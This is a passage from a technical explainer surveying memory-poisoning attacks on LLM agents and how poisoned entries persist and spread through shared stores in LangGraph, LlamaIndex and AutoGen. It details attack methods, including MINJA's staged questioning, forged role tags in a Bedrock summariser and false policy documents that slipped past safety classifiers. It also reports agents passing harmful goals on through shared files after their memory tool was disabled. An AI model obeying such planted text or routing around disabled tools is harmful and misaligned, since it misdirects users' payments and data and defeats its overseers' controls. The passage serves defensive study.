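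None of these measures checks whether a stored statement is true. If an attacker used the 2026 LangChain flaw to forge a message before the upgrade, the patched program will keep loading it as an ordinary record in the history. The application saved the false billing address from the invoice email as plain text, using its own database account. This required no loading flaw, and a secure serializer returns the address to the prompt word for word.

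## What a poisoned entry does over later sessions

A false billing address in memory does no harm until the agent uses it. In the earlier example, this happened in session 9, when the user asked the agent to send a client's invoice. The memory system also saves a record of that session, which might read "Sent the client's invoice to the new billing address." Two entries now support the false address, and the second is an accurate record of the agent's own work.

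Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the first entry survives and propagation when further poisoned entries appear. A propagated entry is either one the system creates after the session in which the poison arrived or a harmless one it rewrites to contain the poison. A developer who deletes only the entry from session 4 leaves the record of session 9 in place, which may be enough to misdirect the next invoice.

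### How MemoryDojo follows an entry

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures both effects. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of separate tasks that an agent carries out with one continuing memory. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 trajectories, all tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed tasks with a memory that already holds about 48 harmless conversations.

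In the main tests, the attacker adds text to one tool result in the first session and does nothing after that. Each domain has its own attack goal, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems:

- A-MEM writes a note about each session and links related notes.
- Graphiti builds a graph of facts about people and things.
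- Letta puts a small "core" memory into every prompt and searches the rest.
- Mem0 extracts facts.
- Memora also extracts facts, but it can return the original session along with them.

A language model judged whether any recognisable part of the attack text was in memory after the first session, and whether it came back in later ones. To measure attack success, Yang and colleagues calculated what they call task-level behavioural reach:

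$$\text{BRT}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j-t_{0,j})}$$

Trajectory $j$ has $T_j$ sessions, and the poison arrives in session $t_{0,j}$. The value of $z_{j,t}$ is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a trajectory has ten sessions, the poison arrives in the first, and the agent makes the attacker's transfer in sessions 4 and 7. The attack has succeeded in two of the nine later sessions, or 22%. A second measure is the share of trajectories in which the attack succeeds at least once, and this trajectory counts as one of them.

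### Results for the five systems

The table gives the results for the single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary attack text and the second is for text that Yang and colleagues adapted to the memory system.

| System | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed after retrieval | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
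| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Four of the systems stored nearly everything, so insertion success doesn't explain the differences between them. In every row of the published figures, the share of later tasks affected equals the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent followed the poisoned entry once it was retrieved. For Letta with the adapted text, this is $0.722 \times 0.641 = 0.463$. This means the agent essentially never pursued the attacker's goal in a session where memory hadn't returned the poisoned entry.

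Graphiti did well because it returns only short facts from its graph, although it stores the full text of each session. In one banking trajectory that Yang and colleagues inspected, the attack text was stored word for word, but the retrieved facts did not include it. Memora is weaker here because a search that matches a harmless fact can also return the session the fact came from, including any attack text in that session.

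Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the poison, probably because it uses a model to extract facts, which leaves some material out. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison*. The attack worked best on memories that kept records intact, somewhat less well on summaries, and least well on extracted facts. Poison in a tool result also did more damage than poison in a user's message.

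Another attack also stored false content more often than that content later took effect. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied GhostWriter, an attack that reaches memory through an agent's tools. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*, GhostWriter got false content into memory about 98% of the time, and the content later took effect about 60% of the time.

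Except for Letta's 64% with the adapted text, the table's rates after retrieval are well below the 60% to 89% that Pulipaka and colleagues measured. Their range covers only tasks related to the false memory, while MemoryDojo's rates cover every later task, including many that give the agent no natural reason to transfer money or mention a hotel.

### Adapting the text to the memory system

Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to adapt the attack text. They gave the model a description of how the target system writes, stores and retrieves memories. The model wrote a new version, a program tested it on made-up tasks with different tools and data from the benchmark, and the model was then told at which stage the attack had failed. An attacker using this method would therefore need to know the victim's memory system, but not the victim's tasks.

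The paper reports that the share of later tasks affected rose by 1.6 percentage points on Graphiti and by 31 on Letta, the smallest and largest increases. On Mem0, more of the text remained after extraction. On Letta and A-MEM, retrieval changed little, and most of the increase came from the agent following the retrieved text more often.

The adapted text also changed when the attack took effect. With ordinary text, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 21% to 25% of the sessions where it first read the text, and less often in later tasks on all five systems. With adapted text, it did so more often in later tasks on all five. On Graphiti, the agent pursued the goal in only 4% of first sessions, but the attack later succeeded at least once in 30% of trajectories. A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of these successes.

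### When the agent writes the copies

Each time a search returned poisoned content, Yang and colleagues checked whether it came from an original entry, a later one or both. With ordinary text, it came only from original entries in 60% to 82% of these cases, depending on the system. The rest, an average of 28% across the five systems, included at least one later entry. With the adapted text, that average rose to 50%.

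The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the session record it saves, so a system can't copy an old entry merely because it was in the prompt. New copies have to come from what the agent wrote or did, or from the memory system rewriting its own entries. An application that saves the whole prompt, including retrieved memories, might accumulate copies faster than these figures suggest.

Later entries were usually retrieved together with the original, and only 1% to 18% of poisoned retrievals contained later entries alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. As the copies increased, the agent also followed a larger share of the poison it retrieved, but this doesn't establish which caused which, because an agent that obeys more often also produces more records of having obeyed.

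Removing duplicates would do little against this kind of copy. Torres and colleagues criticise an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for needing the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. But the session 9 record is worded differently from the session 4 entry and describes a different event, so there is good reason for a deduplication rule to keep both.

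An attacker can also spread the poison over several entries from the start. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes MemCollusion, an attack that combines fragments that look harmless individually. Gao and colleagues found that attacks of this type did only moderately more damage than single entries, because they often work only if the search returns several of the fragments together.

### Other tasks and fuller memories

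In the trajectories that mix domains, the memory systems often retrieved poisoned entries during unrelated tasks, but the agent usually ignored them. Memora retrieved poison in 84% of later tasks in the attacker's chosen domain and 71% of those in other domains. When it did, the agent followed the poison 29% of the time in the chosen domain and 5% of the time in other domains. Graphiti was the only system with no successful attacks outside the chosen domain.

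The effect faded on four of the systems. On Letta, it continued to affect around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the poisoning, most likely because the core memory goes into every prompt.

Letta's position changed completely when the memory already held 48 harmless conversations. The next table compares the mixed-domain trajectories with and without that history.

| System | Retrieved: no history | Retrieved: with history | Tasks affected: no history | Tasks affected: with history | Trajectories affected: with history |
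|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before, so the history protected users mainly by competing with it in later searches. Yang and colleagues think that on Letta, existing memories also influenced what the system promoted to its core memory, so the poison rarely got there. The protection was partial elsewhere. On Memora, the attack affected only about one task in 19 but still reached 45% of trajectories at least once, which may be enough for an attack on payments.

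In another test, the adapted text appeared halfway through the single-domain trajectories, after earlier tasks had filled some of the memory. The share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% on Letta but rose slightly on Mem0, from 21% to 25%, so a fuller memory doesn't reliably weaken an attack.

### Results with other models

Yang and colleagues reused the adapted text with three other models without adjusting it further. The figures below show the share of later tasks affected in the single-domain trajectories.

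| System | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44% | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.3% | 3% | 2% |
| Letta | 46% | 5% | 35% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 2% | 16% | 7% |
| Memora | 30% | 49% | 39% | 32% |

Graphiti had the lowest rate with every model, which suggests that the design of a memory system matters whichever model uses it. The other rankings varied more by model. Memora was worst with GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek, A-MEM with GLM, and Letta with Luna. Luna's figures are high partly because Yang and colleagues had tuned the text against it. They also changed the agent's model and the model inside the memory system together, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

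A model's behavior in the first session can be a poor guide to its behavior in later ones. GPT-5.4 mini pursued the attacker's goal in 48% to 72% of the sessions where it first read the text, far more often than Luna, but in no more than 5% of later tasks with Letta, Mem0 and Graphiti.

### What this means for the three frameworks

MemoryDojo didn't test the memory classes that come with LangChain, LlamaIndex or AutoGen. Its results apply most directly to applications that use Mem0, which developers can connect to both AutoGen and LlamaIndex. However, the benchmark sent Mem0 the whole session, including tool results, whereas developers choose what an AutoGen application adds. If it added only the user's messages, the attack couldn't reach memory directly, though the user might still paste in hostile text.

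The results can guide what developers test in the frameworks' own classes. Like Letta's core memory, LlamaIndex's fact block goes into every prompt, so time alone may not weaken an attacker's claim once it is on the list of facts. LlamaIndex's vector block keeps the original text, as A-MEM and Memora largely do, and those two returned poison most often. However, the vector block's session filter and large batches could make its rate quite different.

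### Genuine memories as protection

In a smaller study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why existing memories help. They re-tested the attack from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* on an agent that answers questions about health records. All staff share its memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, tries to make the agent look up one patient's data when a colleague asks about a different patient.

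The original attack had worked well against nearly empty memories. Sunil and colleagues started with an empty memory and then added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved per request. In the table, "injected" is the paper's own measure, and "succeeded" means the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Memory at the start | Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini: injected | GPT-4o mini: succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B: injected | Llama 3.1 8B: succeeded |
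|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 26% | 6% | 99% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

Genuine records seem to help block the attack partly by taking places in the search results that planted records could otherwise fill. The agent ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A planted record names a second patient, so it matches an ordinary question about the first patient less closely than a genuine record does. With GPT-4o mini, only 26% of attacks got a planted record into the prompt when the agent retrieved three records.

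Second, genuine records show the model how to answer correctly. In the last row, the memory held six genuine records and four planted ones, and the agent retrieved ten, so the planted records were always in the prompt, as they were with an empty memory. But the attack succeeded 38% of the time instead of 62%. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker sent two planted requests in the first row and four in the others. For Llama, the paper uses "injected" to mean that the agent accepted the planted record into memory, so the two effects are harder to tell apart.

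Retrieving more records helped the attacker, even though the extra records included genuine ones. A developer who raises the retrieval limit to give the agent more context may also let in planted text that would otherwise have ranked too low to be retrieved.

The study used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, so a 6% success rate means about three successes. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but they didn't test that. Most of those records would concern other patients and wouldn't be retrieved for the same question. A fuller memory also didn't stop AgentPoison, whose trigger steers the search away from ordinary entries.

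### Attacks that wait

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied the timing of attacks in 2,614 simulated trajectories. According to the colleague's article in Stuff, they compared chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor attacks could pass tests that examined one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

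In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack succeeded. A team that saw the improvement might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. The article doesn't report how often each attack worked, so it supports the case for longer tests but doesn't show how common delayed attacks are.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour as it fills up. *Remembering More, Risking More* tested office assistants with eight memory designs and found that the same agent could be substantially more or less safe depending on how much it had accumulated. Testing an agent with an empty memory before launch therefore doesn't reliably show how safe it will be after six months of use. It isn't obvious whether such a test would overstate or understate the risk, since genuine memories also crowded out poisoned ones in the experiments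 above.

### Demonstrations and real use

The experiments described so far used test agents. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a commercial platform, Amazon Bedrock Agents. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot on the platform with memory switched on and a separate memory for each user.

When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise it and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these memories for up to a year. In the demonstration, the user asks the chatbot to read a web page with hidden text. The text is aimed at the summariser, so the chatbot answers normally and the user notices nothing. In a later session, the chatbot follows the stored instructions and uses its web tool to send the user's conversation to the attacker's server.

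The hidden text forged the tags that mark where the conversation begins and ends in the summariser's prompt, so part of the web page appeared to be outside the conversation, among the developer's instructions. LlamaIndex's vector block may have the same weakness, because it doesn't escape its role tags. Unit 42's result shows that forged tags can mislead a model, but not that an attack on LlamaIndex would succeed.

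Unit 42 left Bedrock's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's prompt-attack policy gives effective protection. Unit 42 attributes the problem to prompt injection in general rather than a flaw in Bedrock. It gives no success rate over repeated attempts. The victim was fictional, so this is evidence that the attack is possible on a real platform, not that anyone has used it.

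There is evidence that companies use memory poisoning for a simpler and less harmful purpose, advertising. Microsoft (2026), in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. The companies were legitimate businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor.

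The companies usually put the instruction behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks it to write a summary and remember the company. The assistant receives this prompt as the user's own message, so the company doesn't have to disguise the instruction as data. Free tools generate these buttons, so a company needs almost no technical skill to add one.

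Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many changed an assistant's memory or its later recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The study covers consumer and office assistants, not agents built with the three frameworks. But a LangChain application would face the same problem if it accepted a prefilled prompt from a link and gave the model a tool for saving preferences. Even strictly separating users' memories wouldn't prevent this, because the entry would be saved in the memory of the person who clicked the link.

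## How one poisoned entry spreads through a shared pool

If colleagues share a memory pool, one person's click on a "Summarize with AI" button can plant an entry that changes the answers they all get. The entry can also reach agents with more authority than the one that saved it, such as an agent that sends invoices.

### Who shares a LangGraph store

A LangGraph store has three main operations. `put` saves an entry under a namespace and a key, `get` fetches an entry by its namespace and key, and `search` returns entries from a namespace, ranked by similarity if the developer has configured an embedding model. LangChain's *Stores* explains that a namespace can represent anything and doesn't have to be specific to a user. Unless the developer adds an access check, only the namespace separates one user's entries from another's.

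| Namespace | Whose sessions read an entry | Who can plant one |
|---|---|---|
| `(user_id, "memories")` | One user's | That user, or an outsider whose text the agent reads for them |
| `(org_id, "memories")` | Every member's | Any member, or an outsider whose text reaches any member's agent |
| `("memories",)` | Everyone's | Any user of the application, or an outsider whose text reaches any user's agent |

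An organisation's namespace gives an outsider more chances as well as more victims. Suppose 50 employees each have an agent that reads their email, and a planted message has a 5% chance of getting any one agent to save a false claim. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx 0.92$$

The attacker could expect to reach two or three people if the namespaces were separate, but a single success in a shared namespace reaches all 50. The true chance of at least one success is probably below 92%, because agents that use the same model tend to accept or reject the same text.

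A constant namespace, shared by all users, can be safe with `get` but unsafe with `search`. One of LangChain's examples stores every user's record in the namespace `("users",)`, with the user's ID as the key. The agent calls `get` with the current user's ID, so it sees only that user's record. If a developer replaced `get` with `search` to find relevant memories, the search would cover every user's records.

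`search` also matches namespaces by prefix. A search under `("acme",)` returns entries from `("acme", "alice", "memories")` and every other namespace that begins with `acme`. A developer could therefore store each employee's entries separately and still search them together at the company level.

If a search has no query, the PostgreSQL store returns the most recently updated entries first. LangGraph returns ten entries by default and omits the rest without a warning. Someone who can write ten new entries to a pool could therefore push all the older ones out of the results. A developer might miss this in testing because the in-memory store lists entries in the order they were added.

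A missing user ID can also create a shared pool. LangChain's JavaScript guide includes a function that saves memories and stops with an error if it has no user ID. The guide's code passes the ID as `userId`, but the function looks for `user_id`, so a developer who copied both would get that error. Changing the function to use a fallback such as `"default"` would remove the error but put all users' memories in one namespace.

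*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar bug that arose during development. The agents had no common way to identify the user, and using the requesting agent's ID instead mixed up different users' memories when several trials ran at once.

### Shared memory in LlamaIndex and AutoGen

LlamaIndex's `AgentWorkflow` runs several agents that hand a task to one another. They share a context, which holds one chat history and state values that the agents' tools can read and change. The workflow adds the state to the latest user message before it calls a model. If a research agent's tool copies a sentence from a web page into the state, the next agent receives that sentence with the user's request. The context normally lasts for one run, but an application can save and reuse it.

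Agents can share entries through a vector store for much longer. LlamaIndex's vector memory block normally filters its results by session, but an ordinary LlamaIndex index has no such filter unless the developer adds one. If several agents search the same index, any of them can retrieve what another stored.

In AutoGen, a developer gives each agent a list of memory objects, and several agents can share the same object. If that object is a `ListMemory`, AutoGen adds each new entry to the system messages of every agent that has the object. An application that saves each agent's final answer in the shared memory for the others to use would also save any false claim in that answer.

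Agents in an AutoGen group chat share messages even without a memory object. When an agent finishes its turn, AutoGen sends its reply to all the other agents, which receive it under the user role with the sender's name attached. By default, if the agent used a tool, the reply is the tool's output. The text of a hostile web page can therefore reach the whole team word for word in a user message. That message carries the name of the agent that opened the page, so the name doesn't show who wrote the text.

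Developers can set `reflect_on_tool_use` so that the agent writes its own reply from the tool's output. The model may then leave out the hostile text or paraphrase it.

Agents can also use an ordinary shared folder as memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used system prompts to give agents harmful goals. Some saved those goals for later agents to pursue, and when the researchers disabled the memory tool, some passed the goals on through shared files. Giving each user a separate namespace won't prevent this if their agents all read the same project folder.

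### From an outsider's email to the finance agent

Suppose a company has two LangGraph agents that share the namespace `("acme", "memories")`. One sorts incoming email and can't send anything. The other handles finance and can send invoices. An outsider emails the company and falsely claims that one client's invoices should now go to a new address.

The sorting agent receives the email as a tool message that includes the sender's address. Its instructions are to save useful facts about clients, so its model calls a memory tool with the client's name and the new address. The tool accepts only the fact, so the saved entry doesn't record who sent the email.

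LangGraph then stores the fact with its key, namespace, and creation and update times. None of these fields identifies the agent or user that made the entry. A developer can add this information to the entry's content, but the store doesn't require it.

A week later, an employee asks the finance agent to send the client an invoice. In LangChain's example of this step, the program searches with the latest message, takes the three best matches and joins their text into a single string, without their dates or namespace. The finance agent's model receives a line about the client's billing address that looks like any other company record, and the agent sends the invoice to the attacker. If the application saves a record of the task, a second entry, written by a trusted agent, now repeats the false address.

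The sorting agent determined where an invoice went, even though it had no permission to send one. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Limiting each agent's tools doesn't solve the problem if less privileged agents can write to the memory of more privileged ones.

Rules about who can read an entry don't solve the problem either. In Lum and Zhang's design, an agent sees another agent's entry only if the entry is marked as shared. They note that this controls who can see an entry but doesn't protect its integrity. The false address would be marked as shared because the finance agent legitimately needs clients' addresses.

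*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where an agent reuses stored content after a summary has changed its form. The memory tool in the invoice example has the same effect.

### MINJA: poisoning by asking questions

The email attack works only if a model selects the outsider's claim to save. If the agent automatically saves its past work, an ordinary user of the same service can poison the memory more easily. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, by Dong, Xu and colleagues, describes one such attack, MINJA.

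The agents in this study keep a memory bank of past tasks that all their users share. Each record contains a question $q_i$ and the agent's reasoning $R_i$. For a new question $q$, the agent retrieves the $k$ records with the most similar questions and gives the model

$$(q_1,R_1),\ \dots,\ (q_k,R_k),\ q$$

The model uses the old records as worked examples and tends to follow their pattern. The attacker can only ask questions and read the answers, and can't edit the memory bank or change anyone else's questions.

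Suppose the attacker wants the agent to look up patient B whenever a colleague asks about patient A. The ideal planted record would combine an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. An agent wouldn't normally produce that reasoning, so the attacker works towards it in stages:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds several sentences falsely explaining that A's data is now in B's record. The agent accepts this, looks up B and saves the question with its reasoning.
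2. The attacker asks again with a slightly shorter explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier record as an example, which helps it repeat the same reasoning.
3. The attacker keeps shortening the explanation until only the ordinary question is left. The agent still looks up B, because its own past records show it doing so.

The last record contains a normal question and false reasoning. When a colleague asks a similar question about patient A, the agent is likely to retrieve this record and copy its approach. The reasoning includes what the study calls a "bridging step", which links A to patient B. Without that step, the switch from one patient to the other would not follow logically.

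Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about health records, RAP shops online, and the third, which the researchers built themselves, answers multiple-choice questions. For each setting, they used nine pairs of victim and target, such as two patients, two medicines or two products.

| Agent and task | Model | Insertion success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
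| EHRAgent, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

Insertion success was above 95% in all six settings. Attack success averaged more than 70% but fell below that in three settings. On unrelated questions, the agents' accuracy dropped by less than 2 percentage points, except on the multiple-choice task, where it dropped by 10. Most of these agents would therefore have seemed to be working normally.

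### What MINJA's success rates depend on

The insertion rate measures how often the agent produced the false reasoning in response to the attacker's questions. EHRAgent and the multiple-choice agent save every task, so any false reasoning they produced went into memory. RAP saves only tasks that the user considers successful, but here the attacker is the user and can approve the result. The rate could be much lower if someone else reviewed each record.

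The memories also started nearly empty, with four records in EHRAgent and none in the others. For each pair, the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 to 50 harmless ones from other users. None of the harmless questions mentioned the victim patient, medicine or product, so those users added no genuine records about it to compete with the planted ones. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, such genuine records helped weaken the attack.

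Records about other patients sometimes reduced the attack's success as well. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient task, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the medicine task, and it hardly changed on the shopping task. They suggest that questions in the patient dataset are short and similar, so records about other patients could displace the planted ones.

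The attack also requires a shared memory bank, because if each user had a separate memory, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account. The study argues that shared banks are common and gives ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. That setting lets OpenAI train on conversations, which is different from putting one user's memories into another user's prompt. A LangGraph application that stores task records under an organisation's namespace would be a closer match.

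GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and newer models may be more likely to question the claim that one patient's data has moved to another's record. But they would have to do so before the attacker removes that explanation, because afterwards the model is given only an ordinary question and what look like its own past answers.

Checking the questions for signs of the attack gave mixed results. When prompted to look for this specific attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack questions on the patient task but none on the shopping or multiple-choice tasks. When given a general prompt about possible risks, it caught 123 of the 135 patient questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

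### A false policy in a shared vector store

MINJA leaves evidence, because the attacker's first questions contain a strange claim about patients' data. A document that resembles a company policy is less conspicuous. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone uploads such a document to a vector store that several agents share.

A reporting system built in LangGraph has three agents. One retrieves policies, another summarises what they require, and the last writes a report. All three search the same ChromaDB collection and receive the top three results for each search. The collection starts with 90 genuine documents, and the system adds the agents' outputs to it after each session. The system doesn't record who supplied a document.

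The attacker can upload one document but can't change the model, the system prompt or anyone's questions. The document is worded like a financial or medical regulation and claims that reports must include an identifier the real rules prohibit, such as a customer number or patient ID. Ahad and colleagues tested 70 of these documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records.

The researchers ran the system with and without each document and compared the share of the three agents whose output contained the prohibited identifier. Five documents had no effect because the model included the identifier even without them. The other 65 raised the share by an average of 69 percentage points with the main model, gpt-oss-20b, and by 51 to 64 points with four other models.

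These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted violations. A text search found the identifier's name in only 19.5% of outputs. The rate was 87.7% when another model, Phi-4, also judged whether each output conveyed the identifier. The researchers explain that many outputs did so without naming it, but most of the counted violations therefore depend on Phi-4's judgment alone.

gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning separately from its answer, which gives more direct evidence of why the agents complied. In 59 of the 65 cases, the reasoning treated the planted document as company policy and cited it as the authority for including the identifier. In the other six, the model complied without mentioning the document.

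According to the paper's abstract, four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints, which covered the upload, the searches and the finished report. The detailed results support this for only two of them, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, and give the number of checkpoints as 508. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload. The paper also claims that all four classifiers passed the 59 cases in which the model cited the document, but only 54 of the 70 documents got past all four.

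AprielGuard's result is still striking because its developers trained it on memory poisoning, and it flagged all five MINJA-style entries in the same test. The policy language seems to explain the difference. When the researchers rewrote five documents as blunt instructions, WildGuard blocked four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian still blocked only one each.

In a longer test, the researchers paired 14 of the most effective documents with each of four models for up to 20 sessions. The share of outputs without a violation fell to about 19% of its starting level by session 5 and stayed there. In 36 of the 56 pairings, every output contained a violation by then. Weaker documents would probably have had less effect, and these tests had no administrator who might notice the false policy and delete it.

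Four of five documents also worked unchanged in the study's AutoGen group chat, which is the only direct evidence here about that setup. The pilot was small, but it suggests that the attack doesn't depend on LangGraph.

### When investigators blame the model

Ahad and colleagues argue that a company would misdiagnose this attack. It would find customer numbers in its reports, conclude that the model was at fault and retrain it. The false policy would still be in the vector store, so the violations would return.

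To test this, they gave the logs of 64 harmful cases to three automated methods for diagnosing agent failures. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third returned an ambiguous result every time. The abstract's claim that the attribution system "confidently blamed the model" in all 64 cases is therefore true of only one of the three methods.

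The researchers compare these results with the 53.5% accuracy that such methods had achieved on ordinary failures. But that figure is for identifying which agent in a team caused a failure, which is a different task from determining whether the fault lies in the model or in its memory. The low scores may therefore be partly due to using the methods for a job they weren't designed to do.

The paper also offers a proof that nobody could tell a poisoned memory from a misaligned model by examining the model's behaviour. The proof replaces the false policy with harmless filler and assumes that nothing in the logs would reveal the difference. That assumption is reasonable only for an investigator who looks at nothing but the model's outputs, because the logs in the proof also include the documents the agents retrieved. A compliance officer could read the false policy there and notice that the company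 had never issued it. In most of the experiment's cases, the model's reasoning would have led the officer to it.

A company can also remove a suspect document and run the same task again. With an automated version of this test, the researchers found the responsible document in 21 of the 24 cases where the violation could be reproduced, with no false alarms in 14 harmless cases.

There is no evidence yet of a company caught in the retraining cycle the paper describes. The paper cites Microsoft's research as documenting 31 such organisations, but those organisations had tried to plant recommendations in other people's assistants.

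### Contamination without an attacker

A shared pool can also give people wrong answers when everyone is honest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied what happens when an agent applies one user's instructions to somebody else's request. (This is a different group from the one behind MemoryDojo.)

In the main example, a user asks how many patients a hospital had last year, and the agent correctly answers for the calendar year. A second user asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves this exchange in shared memory. When a third user asks about last year without defining it, the agent applies the second user's definition and gives the wrong answer.

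The researchers distinguish contamination of meaning, as in this example, from contamination of data handling and of procedure. An agent might round one user's costs to whole numbers because another user wanted that, or leave out messages containing links because a colleague once considered them automated.

They wrote 34 instructions that were reasonable for one user but would mislead the agent on another's request. They paired each with up to three related tasks from other users, all of which the agent could complete correctly without the instruction in memory. They ran each pair three times and measured how often the instruction changed the result.

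The tests used GPT-4o and two types of pool. EHRAgent used two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, and retrieved past tasks from a shared memory bank. The other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace and received the full conversation history of all its users.

In another test, a model cleaned each exchange before the agent saved it. The model removed personal preferences, special definitions and unusual procedures, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest. The table shows contamination rates before and after this step.

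| Type of contamination | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Data handling | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| Overall | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The researchers designed the instructions to cause errors and chose later tasks on related subjects, so these rates don't show how often colleagues would mislead one another in ordinary use. The results show that when such a conflict arises, the agent often fails to recognise that an instruction applied only to the person who gave it.

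Cleaning worked well in Slack because the shared history contained only text. EHRAgent also saves the program code it wrote for each task. For example, the cleaning step removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the rounding function in the code, and the agent copied that function into later programs. Procedures were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program and no single line contained the instruction.

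Many of the errors would be hard for users to notice. The third user in the hospital example gets a plausible number and has no reason to suspect that it answers a colleague's question. On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers that the agent presented as normal results. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, often because the borrowed code didn't run on the more complicated database. In those cases, users would at least know to try again.

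## What sharing memory gains and costs

Developers build shared memory pools despite the risk of contamination because the pools save work. If one employee's agent has looked up a client's payment terms, other agents can reuse the answer. Agents can also learn from tasks that others have completed, and those working on the same job can start from the same facts.

### What researchers have measured

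The best-supported benefit of sharing memory is less repeated work. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated five users asking questions about 609 news articles. Six agents each searched one subject area, such as business or health. With isolated memories, the agents could reuse only what they had found for the same user, while a shared memory also let them reuse what they had found for the others.

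Sharing cut calls to outside resources, such as article searches, by up to 61% when half the questions were common to all users, and by 59% when three-quarters were. Accuracy was similar with and without sharing. The researchers created the overlap by giving every user some of the same questions, so the reduction should be smaller at a company whose staff ask about unrelated matters.

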